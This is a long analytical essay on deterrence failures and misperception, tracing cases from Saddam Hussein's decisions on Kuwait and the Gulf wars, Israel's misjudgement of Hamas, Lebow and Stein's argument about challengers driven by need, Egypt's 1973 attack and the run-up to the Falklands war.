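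The 1990 Kuwait crisis may have begun with a weak American signal. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, that the United States took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. According to *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, she later claimed that the Iraqis had cut or falsified the transcript they leaked, and that Saddam had ignored "repeated and crystal-clear warnings". *Emotion, Revolutionary States, and Conflict Initiation* describes the view that Washington's signals were so mixed that invading was a reasonable but mistaken gamble.

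*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), which draws on Iraqi, American and British archives, disputes the idea that Saddam invaded because he presumed Washington would tolerate it. By early 1990 he thought Soviet decline would leave American power unchecked for about five years, and he feared the United States and Israel would use that time to undermine his regime. Kuwait was hurting Iraq's economy by pumping more oil than its agreed quota, and by the summer he had decided that the Kuwaiti royal family was part of the plot. This is an extreme form of the belief in a unified and hostile opponent. If he held it sincerely, a clearer warning from Glaspie might only have confirmed it.

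After the 1991 war, Washington and the Security Council mainly wanted Iraq to disarm. Schelling distinguished compellence, which tries to make a state act, from deterrence, which tries to keep it from acting, but both depend on whether the target believes the threat. Iraq tested the threat almost at once by blocking inspectors while the forces that had driven it out of Kuwait were still close by. The Council responded by sending two Swedish diplomats to Baghdad. In a passage reproduced in the American Power blog post *Chronic Misperception and U.S.-Iraq Conflict* (2011), Duelfer and Dyson say that Saddam saw weakness in this response and from then on treated inspections as a process of testing and bargaining. His reaction can be explained without a psychological theory. He had broken the ceasefire terms and little had happened to him, so he judged the threat less credible.

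Saddam Hussein also had reason to doubt that complying would end the sanctions. In its resolutions, the UN Security Council had promised to lift them once Iraq satisfied the inspectors. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, answered a question about lifting them by offering a dialogue with a "successor regime".

The two governments then misread each other over the weapons themselves. Iraq had secretly destroyed its remaining banned weapons without documenting it, according to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. Writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Duelfer says that Baghdad made critical decisions about inspectors in 1998 on the assumption that the Americans knew the weapons were gone. Washington did not know this, and when the inspectors left that year, it lost its only detailed source. Its analysts filled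 the gap with guesses based on Saddam's past behavior. The American error was easy to make, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Only Hussein Had Full Picture* (2004) reported that Saddam astonished his own generals shortly before the invasion by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons.

Saddam's error about American resolve is harder to excuse. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010), a study of captured records, traces it to the lessons he drew from the 1991 war, which he counted as a success because he had survived it. Iraq's defence ministry estimated that it had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft, while the coalition initially counted 38 fixed-wing losses to enemy action. Iraqi troops seized the Saudi town of Khafji but lost it within days, and one brigade was almost wiped out. Iraq's war college taught the battle as an important case study. Iraq aimed about half of its 88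 missiles at Israel, where they killed two people. In 2001 Iraqi military intelligence listed the Israeli defence ministry and the Dimona nuclear reactor among the targets hit effectively.

From this Saddam concluded that the United States could hurt Iraq but would stop short of complete victory. In late 2002 he told a reporter that "time is working for us", and the following January he said publicly that America had been stronger in 1991. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, he also doubted that the Americans would accept heavy casualties and counted on France and Russia to protect him. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) lists errors about third states among the forms of misperception most relevant to war.

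In October 1994 Saddam's son Qusay told Republican Guard commanders of a decision to invade Kuwait again, and some of them cautiously warned that they could not beat the Americans. Saddam replied that they were thinking in numbers, whereas he understood it as a spiritual battle. Iraqi divisions moved towards the border that month, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and Iraq pulled back. The American deployment seems to have changed his mind when his officers' arguments had not, which fits Jervis's view that only dramatic events shake a settled image. It also shows that a badly biased leader can still be deterred.

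Better information might not have prevented the 2003 Iraq war. A government that wanted Saddam gone could have invaded Iraq even knowing it was disarmed, and Albright's remark suggests that this wish predated the Bush administration. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* calls Steve Coll's 2024 book *The Achilles Trap* the best version to date of the argument that mutual misperception caused the war. That argument is most convincing about the 1990s, when Washington had not yet decided to invade and each side's mistakes were still reinforcing the other's.

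### Israel and Hamas before October 2023

A defender can also wrongly believe that its threat is working. Israel made this mistake about Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, as it had about Egypt fifty years earlier. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and uninterested in a full-scale war. On 7 October 2023, Hamas sent thousands of fighters into Israel.

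Israeli officers obtained a Hamas plan for an assault like that of October 7, 2023, more than a year before it happened. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that officials had thought such an assault beyond Hamas's abilities. When an intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

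Israeli officials seem to have counted Hamas's restraint as confirmation that it was deterred. Hamas had stayed out of the fighting when Israel clashed with Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. But a movement preparing a surprise attack would have stayed out too, and by the arithmetic above, evidence that is equally likely whether or not the opponent is deterred should not change the estimate.

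Even a well-founded belief would not have justified leaving the border so thinly guarded. Jervis made a similar point about Pearl Harbor. He argued that it was unreasonable to expect commanders to foresee the attack or stay on constant alert, but that they should have looked for some modest precaution in case they were wrong.

### Telling bias from honest error

None of these mistakes is proof of bias in itself, because a rational observer with poor information will also be wrong, sometimes disastrously. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses formal models in which imperfect information alone can produce conflict. Jervis grants much of this. He quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that results in his laboratory contradicted the laws of nature every hour, and that he attributed them to experimental error because research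 would otherwise be impossible. Jervis adds that leaders who turn out to be right explain away awkward evidence in much the same way as those who turn out to be wrong.

A better test of bias is how beliefs change over time. Suppose a challenger initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the defender is not bluffing, then receives warnings as informative as the call-up of reserves. A challenger that reasons correctly raises its estimate to 25 per cent after the first warning and still attacks, so one ignored warning is little evidence of bias. Its estimate should rise to 50 per cent after a second, independent warning and 75 per cent after a third. A challenger that thinks eight bluffers in ten would send the same signals reaches only 14 per cent after all three. So small a change is evidence of bias, provided that the warnings were independent and that a bluffer would have been unlikely to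 send them. A rational challenger may give very little weight to even a hundred speeches if a bluffer could make them just as easily.

Honest mistakes about many separate questions should go in both directions, but nearly all of Saddam's flattered Iraq, whether they concerned aircraft, Khafji, the missiles or even the American election of 1992, which he believed he had helped George H. W. Bush to lose. This pattern could still have an innocent cause if every estimate rested on the same bad source, and his officers did lie to him, but they lied because he punished people who told him the truth. In 1994 he gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had defeated them and told them to find the errors.

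This test works for one leader's judgements but not for a collection of wars. Underestimating an opponent's resolve helps cause wars, so a historian who studies wars will find many examples of it. Overestimating an opponent leaves less evidence. In the 1930s, British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, which made Britain easier to deter than an accurate estimate would have.

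In *Psychology and Security*, a later look back at his own work, Jervis admits that his 1976 book left out emotion and tried to explain the avoidance of painful trade-offs in purely cognitive terms. His 1982 article had suggested a way to tell unmotivated from motivated bias: people would correct an unmotivated error if somebody pointed it out. In December 1995 a Republican Guard officer named Hamdani told Saddam at a military conference that Iraq could not match American technology and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam answered that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. The air force had been due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but it changed the report to say that its capability would grow.

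## Case studies of leaders who challenge out of need

If Hamdani was right, Saddam's policy was leading his country to ruin, so Saddam had a strong reason to want him to be wrong. Lebow and Stein put motivated biases of this kind at the centre of their case against deterrence theory. They argued that many challengers attack because a worsening military position or trouble at home has trapped them, and that trapped leaders tend to believe the attack will succeed. They set out the argument at length in their 1987 article *Beyond Deterrence*.

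### Opportunity and need

Classical deterrence theorists take the challenger's hostility as given and expect the challenger to attack when it sees an opening, so they advise defenders to leave no openings. Lebow and Stein thought that hostility varies with circumstances. In their view, a leader with no pressing need will probably let an opening pass, while a desperate leader may attack without an opening or imagine one that doesn't exist.

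| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressing need** | Both sides of the debate expect a challenge | Deterrence theorists expect none; Lebow and Stein think one quite possible |
| **No pressing need** | Deterrence theorists expect a challenge; Lebow and Stein think one unlikely | Neither side expects a challenge |

Lebow and Stein's ten main cases run from the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in 1898 to the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Deterrence failed in all ten, so they can show desperate leaders challenging strong defenders. The other half of the argument, that contented leaders pass up chances to attack weak defenders, therefore has little direct evidence behind it.

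A leader can act out of both need and opportunity. Lebow classified Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 as opportunistic, along with India's invasion of Pakistan in 1971 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. But he acknowledged that Saddam may also have feared that Iran would export its revolution and overthrow him. Classifying such a case requires deciding which motive mattered more.

### The 1981 study

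The argument grew out of *Between Peace and War*, which Lebow published in 1981. Lebow thought that a crisis could itself decide whether two rivals fought or drew back, whereas most students of war since Thucydides have treated immediate causes as minor compared with long-term ones. He compared 26 crises from about 1898 to 1967 in which at least one state thought war possible, according to *Boekbespreking van: Between Peace and War*, a Dutch review by Krook (1987). A description of the 1984 paperback gives the number as 27.

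Lebow sorted the crises by what the initiator wanted. In a "justification of hostility" crisis, the initiator's leaders have already decided on war and want a pretext, as Austria-Hungary's leaders did with Serbia in 1914. In a "spinoff" crisis, a state already at war confronts another country to improve its chances in the first war. Neither side wants this new war, but every spinoff crisis in the sample led to war. In a brinkmanship crisis, the initiator hopes to frighten the other side into giving way without a fight.

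More than half of the crises were brinkmanship crises, which are the ones that test deterrence theory. If the theory is right, they should mostly follow signs that the defender's commitment is weak. Lebow examined whether the defender had clearly defined its commitment, had publicised it, had the means to defend it and had shown the resolve to do so. In most of the brinkmanship crises the defender appeared to have met all four conditions, and the initiator had good evidence of weakness in only a minority. Most initiators had to back down or fight. Krook reports that in all five brinkmanship crises that led to war, the initiator's leaders had also misjudged the military balance.

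The initiators all faced a serious political threat at home or abroad and were convinced that the other side would back down. In the first Moroccan crisis, for example, Germany was trying to break what it saw as its encirclement by other powers.

The finding depends on how one judges whether a commitment looked credible. Lebow asked how it would have looked to disinterested third parties rather than to the challenger. He had a good reason, since any challenge could otherwise count as proof that the threat had not been credible. But the third party is usually a historian who knows what the defender went on to do. Lebow's introduction cites experiments showing that people raise their estimate of an outcome's probability once it has happened. A scholar who knows that Britain stood firm at Fashoda may think its resolve was more obvious than it seemed to French leaders at the time.

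The evidence of need has a similar weakness. Lebow claimed only that leaders felt pressure and left open whether it was real. But leaders who start a dangerous confrontation have good reason to say they had no choice, whether or not they believed it. Krook also thought that Lebow relied too heavily on psychology, and that his types might not hold for other crises because he had derived them from these cases.

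### From need to confidence

Lebow and Stein's explanation can be set out in five steps. Germany in 1914 illustrates all of them.

1. The status quo becomes unbearable. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia planned to enlarge its standing army by 40 per cent by 1917 while building railways to move it west faster.
2. Leaders decide that they have to act. Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia because it feared losing its principal ally.
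3. Because they have to act, they come to believe that acting will succeed. German leaders persuaded themselves that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without drawing in the other great powers.
4. They discount warnings. Apart from one moment of hesitation by the chancellor, Berlin urged Vienna throughout the crisis to ignore pleas for moderation.
5. The defender's threats add to the pressure. Russia mobilised as a deterrent, which alarmed generals whose plans depended on striking first.

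For the middle steps, Lebow and Stein relied on defensive avoidance, a pattern the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described in 1977. A person who sees serious risk in every option feels stress and searches for a better one. If the search seems hopeless, and he can neither postpone the decision nor hand it to somebody else, he chooses the least bad option. He then makes the choice easier to accept by what Janis and Mann called bolstering, which means exaggerating its benefits, playing down its drawbacks and avoiding anyone who might point out its faults.

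Bolstering can spread through a government once officials learn what their leaders want to hear. Lebow found this in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War in 1950, and in India during its border dispute with China in 1962. In each case leaders had committed themselves to a risky policy, and the reports that reached them supported it.

The German case is more complicated than the five steps suggest. The political scientist Jack Snyder, who wrote about 1914 for *Psychology and Deterrence*, found that the generals began by exaggerating their neighbours' hostility, not their own chances of victory. They concluded that a war on two fronts was inevitable, then chose an offensive as the least bad plan. Bolstering does not explain that first error, because exaggerated fear is not comforting. The politicians' belief that the war would stay local fits the theory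 better, unless the historian Fritz Fischer was right to argue in the 1960s that Berlin knowingly accepted the risk of a European war. Lebow added a chapter of new evidence on the First World War to the 2020 revised edition of *Between Peace and War*.

The fifth step matters most to a defender, because a stronger threat can provoke the attack. Lebow's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech to let Moscow know that Washington knew it had nuclear superiority. Kennedy hoped this would restrain Khrushchev, who had been issuing ultimatums over Berlin. Lebow thinks it frightened the Soviet leaders, who would have realised that the Americans had located their few long-range missiles, making them of little use for striking back. The Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and placing some in Cuba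 was a quick way to restore the balance.

Soviet testimony supports this in part. In October 1987, Lebow and other scholars met former members of the Kennedy administration and three Soviet officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Soviet participants named the nuclear imbalance as a motive, along with protecting Cuba from an expected invasion and gaining equal standing with the United States. They disagreed about which had mattered most, and none of them mentioned Gilpatric's speech. Fedor Burlatsky, a former Khrushchev speechwriter, thought the trigger was the deployment of American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy had gone ahead with those missiles because he feared cancelling them would look weak, so his decision is perhaps a better example than Gilpatric's speech of a deterrent provoking a challenge.

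But the Soviet participants were recalling events from 25 years earlier, and their accounts did not obviously describe self-deception. Georgi Shakhnazarov, of the party's Central Committee, said the deployment was a way to reach parity without spending resources the country did not have. He seems to describe a leader who needed parity and found a cheap way to get it.

### Need without bias

Need and bias usually appear together in these histories, but either alone can make a threat fail. Suppose again that success is worth 10 to the challenger and a resisted challenge is worth −20. If the true chance of resistance is 60 per cent, attacking has a true expected value of −8.

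| Status quo | Attacks if it puts resistance below | Its estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 50% | 60% | Holds back |
| −5 | 50% | 30% | Attacks, through wishful thinking |
| −12 | about 73% | 60% | Attacks, with a correct estimate |

A challenger at −5 with an accurate estimate is unhappy, but it does not attack because attacking would leave it worse off. If wishful thinking cuts its estimate to 30 per cent, an attack seems to be worth 1, so it attacks. The challenger at −12 attacks even with an accurate estimate, because it expects to lose 8 by attacking and 12 by waiting. More accurate information about the defender would not stop it.

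Need also reduces how much self-deception an attack requires. A challenger whose status quo is worth 0 has to lower its estimate of the risk from 60 per cent to below 33 per cent before it will attack. If the status quo is worth −5, the estimate only has to fall below 50 per cent.

Rational theorists can therefore reply that leaders who challenge out of need place a low value on the status quo, which expected-utility theory has always allowed. George and Smoke, though critics of deterrence theory, thought a broader version of rational choice could include domestic politics. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *Rationalist Theories of War*, include a peace that is worse than war among the rationalist explanations of war, along with mutual optimism and shifts in power.

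Even a threat that backfires can fit the rational model. A 60 per cent chance of resistance deters the clear-eyed challenger who values the status quo at −5. The defender imposes an embargo to show its resolve, and the challenger raises its estimate to 70 per cent. If the embargo also cuts the value of the status quo to −14, the challenger will attack at any chance of resistance below 80 per cent. The embargo then causes the war, even though it has made the defender's threat more credible.

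Something like this may have happened to Japan in 1941. In July and August the United States and other Western powers froze Japanese assets and then cut off oil, hoping to moderate Tokyo's policy. Japanese leaders feared that they would lose the means to continue their war in China and eventually be at their adversaries' mercy, and they attacked in December.

Lebow had two answers to the rationalists. First, theorists who add honour, alliances and a leader's hold on office to the calculation need to know how much each counts, which deterrence theory does not specify. His second, deeper answer concerns beliefs as well as values. Expected-utility theory treats the value of an outcome and its probability as separate inputs. A leader who dreads the status quo may be willing to run a 60 per cent risk, but his dread should not make him estimate that risk at 30 per cent. If it does, a model that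 includes his need but not its effect on his beliefs will give the wrong prediction, as it would for the wishful challenger at −5.

This difference can make the more desperate challenger easier to deter. Suppose the defender raises the challenger's loss from a resisted challenge from 20 to 30 without making the status quo worse. The threshold for the clear-eyed challenger at −12 falls to 55 per cent, below its estimate of 60 per cent, so it holds back. The threshold for the wishful challenger at −5 falls to 37.5 per cent, still above its estimate of 30 per cent, so it attacks.

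### Evidence that would separate them

To show that need distorts a leader's beliefs, a researcher has to find that the leader's estimate changes with the need while the information stays the same, not just that the estimate is bad.

The order of events can help show whether optimism led a cabinet to act. If the cabinet became optimistic before it decided to act, optimism may have been its reason. If it became optimistic only after concluding that it had no choice, and received no new intelligence in between, motivated bias is the more likely explanation. A researcher can also compare the leaders' estimates with those of officials who read the same reports but had no stake in the policy. Leaders in similar trouble who held back would need to be studied in the same way, since they may have been just as optimistic.

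The evidence on Japan is mixed. Its leaders recognised that the United States was much stronger and believed that the balance would never again be so favourable to them. In this they seem to match the clear-eyed challenger in the table. But they also expected Washington to accept a heavy early defeat and leave Japan a free hand in the western Pacific, which Lebow attributes to wishful thinking. Their error, if it was one, was about how long and how hard the Americans would fight, and therefore how much damage American resistance would do. A desperate but rational government might have gone to war on the same slim hope, so judging the case depends on how likely Japan's leaders really thought that outcome was. Other challenges by a weaker state in this literature include Egypt's in 1973 and Argentina's in 1982.

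### Trouble at home

Lebow argued, in Levy's summary in *Domestic Politics and War*, that leaders' political interests at home often lead them to defy a threat even when it is credible and the defender has adequate military strength.

Domestic pressure can work in more than one way. A government already in a quarrel may fear that its army or public will remove it if it gives way. Another may start a quarrel to distract people from hardship at home, which scholars call diversionary war. Jonathan Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) opens with the advice that Shakespeare's Henry IV gives his son, "to busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". Powell also cites Levy's broad definition of diversion as the use of force for domestic political purposes.

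The research gives diversion weak support. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, reports that two decades of statistical tests had produced mixed and often contradictory results on whether domestic unrest leads to conflict abroad. He therefore tested the theory on two "most likely" cases, which it should explain most easily: Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. If a theory fails in such cases, there is less reason to trust it elsewhere. Fravel found surprisingly little evidence of diversion in either case.

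Two cases can't show that diversion never happens, and the statistical findings could conflict even if it does. Unrest may tempt some governments to fight while leaving others too weak to try. Rivals may also avoid provoking a government they know to be in trouble, in which case counting conflicts alone would not reveal the temptation.

The mixed results from tests of diversion are still a problem for Lebow. If governments in general face serious trouble at home as often as his initiators did, that trouble does not explain the initiators' challenges. The tests make the comparison missing from his crises, and so far they have not consistently shown that troubled governments are more likely to fight.

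The evidence is weaker against the other forms of need. A government that did not seek a dispute can still fear being overthrown if it concedes, and a state can face strategic decline without domestic unrest. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino 2019) reinterprets the Falklands case in terms of Argentina's decline. Japan's fear of losing its oil did not depend on unrest either.

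Dan Reiter's recent book describes most leaders as more prudent than Lebow's initiators. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Reiter argues that leaders tend to recognise and avoid risky tactics, and he finds essentially no case in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion. Lebow also found that brinkmanship usually went badly for the side that tried it. Lebow and Stein can accept that most leaders are careful, since they held that leaders resort to force only in extraordinary circumstances. But a defender would need to know beforehand which circumstances those are.

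## Two weaker challengers: Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982

Egypt attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain on 2 April 1982. Each time the weaker state struck first and surprised the stronger one. In *Psychology and Deterrence*, Stein, writing about Egypt, and Lebow, writing about Argentina, both described leaders under so much pressure that the other side's superior strength did not stop them. An important difference is that Israel had made its threat plain and had carried it out before, whereas it is doubtful that Britain made a threat at all.

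### Egypt's weakness and Israel's threat

The Arab side was stronger on paper. Elli Lieberman, who defended deterrence theory against Stein in the 1995 monograph *Deterrence theory*, gives the ratios of Arab to Israeli forces before the 1967 and 1973 wars.

| | 1967 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.47 to 1 | 2.54 to 1 |
| Tanks | 1.71 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Troops | 1.09 to 1 | 2.16 to 1 |

Yet Egypt's own commanders, like the superpowers, thought that Egypt would lose a general war. Israel was much better at air combat and fast-moving tank battles, and retaking the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, would have involved both.

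Egypt had also learned that Israel would fight for the Sinai. From March 1969 to August 1970 it waged the War of Attrition, shelling Israeli positions along the Suez Canal to make the occupation too costly. Israel replied with air raids deep inside Egypt. President Nasser had insisted that he would accept no ceasefire without an Israeli withdrawal, but he eventually accepted one. Stein and Lieberman agree that Egyptian leaders expected Israel to fight if they attacked again. Egypt therefore put the chance of resistance, *p* in the earlier arithmetic, close to 1, so doubts about Israel's credibility cannot explain the attack.

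### Sadat's stalled diplomacy

Anwar Sadat became president after Nasser died in September 1970. He wanted the Sinai back, but Stein noticed that he and his advisers spoke less about territory than about humiliation. Sadat called the issue "to be or not to be". Lieberman finds this emphasis on humiliation less odd than Stein did, because losing the Sinai had cost Egypt its standing among the Arab states and left it dependent on Saudi money.

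In February 1971 Sadat offered to reopen the Suez Canal in return for a partial Israeli withdrawal, and then to sign a peace treaty in return for a full withdrawal. Israel was willing to pull back some distance, but not to let the Egyptian army follow. Its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, would consider at most 750 Egyptian soldiers east of the canal. Sadat wanted troops across the canal and a timetable for Israel's withdrawal from the rest of the Sinai.

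In July 1972 Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers and got almost nothing from Washington in return. He had already declared a "year of decision" more than once and let it pass without acting. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, admitting years later that the Americans had not taken Sadat very seriously because he kept making terrible threats and never carried them out.

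### The limited crossing

Sadat considered attacking in 1971, 1972 and early 1973. His commanders talked him out of it because their only plan was for an all-out war. They also feared more Israeli raids on Egyptian cities, which they could not counter.

At a meeting on 6 June 1972, Sadat's chief of intelligence reported that Israel's superiority in the air was still decisive. Sadat asked what Egypt would do if it had to fight for political reasons before it could neutralise the threat to its interior. Lieberman treats this question as the turning point, because it led the high command to look for an option between diplomacy and all-out war.

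The plan that followed was modest. Egyptian troops would cross the canal, take Israel's line of forts on the east bank and set up five bridgeheads 10 to 15 kilometres deep. Anti-aircraft missiles would keep the Israeli air force away, and infantry with anti-tank missiles would wait for the Israeli armour to counterattack. Sadat wanted a limited success that would make Israel and the United States reconsider their positions, and he did not need to conquer the Sinai to achieve it.

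Some of Sadat's senior officers still refused to prepare for even a limited attack, and he dismissed them in October 1972. Soviet arms began to arrive faster in early 1973. By August they included Scud missiles, which could reach Israeli cities and so let Egypt retaliate for raids on its own cities.

The expected-utility model can represent this change. Suppose Egypt valued the status quo at −5 and an all-out war that Israel was certain to fight at −20. Egypt would stay at peace, however unhappy it was. If the missiles made a limited war worth −3, Egypt would attack, even though it was still certain that Israel would fight. The new plan made Israeli resistance less harmful to Egypt but no less likely, so Egypt could choose to attack without misjudging Israel's resolve.

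### The war

Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. According to the Hudson Institute, nearly 100,000 Egyptian soldiers with 1,300 tanks faced about 450 Israeli reservists in the canal forts. Israeli tanks counterattacked on 8 October, much as the Egyptian planners had hoped, and one unit lost 22 of its 25 tanks in five minutes.

Sadat had what he had gone to war for, but he rejected a proposed ceasefire that would have left his troops where they stood. On 14 October he sent his tanks east, beyond the cover of the missiles. By evening Egypt had lost about 280 tanks, according to an Israeli estimate. Israeli forces then crossed the canal westwards and surrounded the Egyptian Third Army. The war killed about 15,600 Egyptians and Syrians and 2,569 Israelis.

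### The Israeli "conception"

After the war a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, examined why Israel had been caught unprepared. It blamed what the head of military intelligence, Eli Ze'ira, had called the "conception". This was the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons, including long-range bombers, to paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch a major attack without Egypt.

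The first assumption described Egyptian thinking quite well until mid-1972, because Sadat's generals held much the same view. It became outdated when they adopted a plan that required them to defend only a strip of airspace over the canal. The plan was neither a general attack on the Sinai nor another war of attrition, the two possibilities Israeli planners had prepared for.

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack. On 5 October Israel learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its officers' families from Cairo and Damascus. Ze'ira still thought war very unlikely. The Egyptian army had mobilised 22 times in 1972 and 1973, and when Israel partly mobilised after an alarm in spring 1973, no attack came. Ze'ira's reputation rose because he had opposed that mobilisation. Even an unbiased analyst would have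 given less weight to Egyptian mobilisations after so many false alarms, but the Soviet evacuation was a new kind of evidence.

American analysts made the same mistake. Cohen and Davis, in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, quote a December 1972 memorandum in which the CIA concluded that Sadat had damaged his "already meager military options" by sending the Soviet advisers home. Even on 6 October 1973, the CIA listed the signs of an attack in a bulletin but judged that starting a war "makes little sense" for Sadat at that point. An earlier American estimate had reported that he believed fighting would draw the superpowers into the search for a settlement, which was close to his actual reason for going to war.

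Cohen and Davis blame a simplified deterrence theory in which a weaker state never attacks a stronger one. Ellsberg's model contains no such rule. But it takes the challenger's values as given, as the critics had complained, and the analysts assumed that Sadat would judge a war by whether he could win it.

Belief in deterrence was probably not the only reason Israel was unprepared. According to The Cairo Review, Mordechai Gazit, a senior aide to Meir, thought Dayan and the chief of staff failed to call up reserves early in October because they trusted the standing army to hold. A government that expects to win easily has less reason to worry about whether its threat is working.

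### Stein against Lieberman

Stein drew three lessons from 1973. The first was that military inferiority deters only for a time. Planners treat the defender's superiority as "an obstacle to be overcome", and they are ingenious enough that finding a way round it is "only a matter of time". The second concerned trends in military strength. Sadat believed that Egypt's strength had peaked, so he attacked while he could, as Japan had in 1941. The third was that Sadat waited while diplomacy seemed promising and went to war when he lost hope in it.

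Lieberman's answer to the second point is convincing. At the June 1972 meeting, the chief of staff, Saad el-Shazli, told Sadat that the military gap would stay the same or widen, yet Egypt did not attack for another sixteen months. A month after the meeting, Sadat sent home the Soviet personnel who helped run his air defences. He is unlikely to have started by weakening his forces if he thought they were at their strongest and wanted to use them.

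Lieberman makes a broader argument from the same dates. Egypt's need was acute from 1971 to 1973, but it attacked only in 1973, when it had a workable plan and the weapons for it, so need alone cannot explain the timing. This is a better test than a list of failures because it compares the months when deterrence held with the month when it failed, under the same leader and in the same dispute.

He goes too far when he counts the war as evidence that deterrence succeeded. He argues that Israel's reputation had closed off the more dangerous options, so Egypt fought for a narrow strip of desert. He borrows from Yitzhak Rabin, later Israel's prime minister, who said that deterrence had "deflected" the challenger to something less dangerous. But if both peace and a limited war count as successes, very little could count as a failure. It seems clearer to say that Israel deterred an attempt to reconquer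 the Sinai but failed to deter a crossing of the canal, which is the kind of distinction George and Smoke had asked for.

Need also matters more in Lieberman's account than he acknowledges. In June 1972 Sadat asked what to do if politics forced Egypt to fight, a question a contented leader would have had no reason to ask. When Israel's strength deterred his generals, he replaced them. The pressure on Sadat led Egypt to look for an opportunity, and Stein's phrase about an obstacle to be overcome describes that search well. Her suggestion that such a search was bound to succeed is less convincing.

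Sadat knew that Egypt was weaker and that Israel would fight, so the Egyptian case does not show motivated bias. He resembles the challenger in the earlier table who estimates correctly and attacks anyway because the status quo is so bad.

### What the archives add

Stein's third lesson, about diplomacy, has gained support since Lieberman wrote. Lieberman argued that Egypt had hoped for a settlement at the same time as it lacked a military plan, so nobody could tell which had prevented war. He also blamed the failure of the talks on the wide gap between the two sides and on Sadat's refusal to accept the full peace that Israel wanted. In his account, Israel was ready to give up the Sinai in return.

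Quandt (2023) gives a different account in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, drawing on American and Israeli files that have opened since. William Quandt, who ran the Middle East office of the US National Security Council during the war, reports that Meir wanted to keep perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the Sinai as a buffer and understood that no Egyptian leader could agree to it. She relied on deterrence instead, and believed that Israel would win a war if deterrence failed.

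In February and May 1973 Sadat's adviser Hafiz Ismail met Kissinger secretly. Egypt was moving towards a settlement in which it would regain sovereignty over the Sinai while Israel withdrew gradually and security arrangements limited Egypt's use of the territory. Sadat was also prepared to make an agreement that did not depend on Syria, Jordan or the Palestinians. According to most Egyptian accounts, the final decision for war came after the American-Soviet summit in June, which seemed to show that Washington had no plans for a new diplomatic effort. Quandt concludes that a major diplomatic initiative in mid-1973 could have prevented the war.

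This weakens Lieberman's argument, because in the first half of 1973 Sadat had a limited plan and a diplomatic channel, and he was still using the channel. It does not refute it, because the Scuds had not all arrived and he may have been filling time until they did. In October 1972 he had told his generals that his 1971 peace offer was partly a way to gain time, but he was trying to get them to prepare for war and had reason to sound warlike. Quandt notes that Arab records remain far thinner than American and Israeli ones, so the best evidence of what Sadat intended may still be in Cairo.

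The war did lead to negotiations. Ofer Israeli argues that it led directly to the Camp David accords of 1978, in which Egypt put an agreement with Israel ahead of its ties with other Arab states. In Quandt's view, Sadat settled there for much the same terms that Ismail had been discussing five years earlier. If so, the limited war achieved its political purpose, but with very heavy losses and for terms that may have been available without it.

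### Britain's position in the Falklands

The Falklands lie about 300 miles from Argentina and 8,000 from Britain, which had held them since 1833. Argentina calls them the Malvinas and regards them as stolen. Britain was much stronger, with nuclear weapons and a far larger navy, but it normally kept only about 40 Royal Marines in the islands and, in the southern summer, the lightly armed ice patrol ship HMS *Endurance*. Argentina could take the islands at any time, so only the prospect that Britain would retake them might deter it.

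Successive British governments did little to create that prospect. Late in 1976 Britain found that Argentina had set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island further south. It protested but did not remove the base. In November 1977, during a tense period in the talks, James Callaghan's government sent a nuclear submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic, but kept the deployment secret. Lord Franks, who led the official British inquiry after the war, found no evidence that Argentina ever knew about the ships. If it did not know, they could not have deterred it.

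In June 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw *Endurance* to save money. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, objected several times. Franks's committee cites an intelligence report from that September that an Argentine diplomat had described the withdrawal as a deliberate political gesture. The defence secretary, John Nott, was also cutting the surface fleet, and in early 1982 Britain agreed to sell the aircraft carrier *Invincible* to Australia. Britain did not intend any of these decisions as a message to Buenos Aires, but the Argentine government had little other evidence for judging whether Britain would fight.

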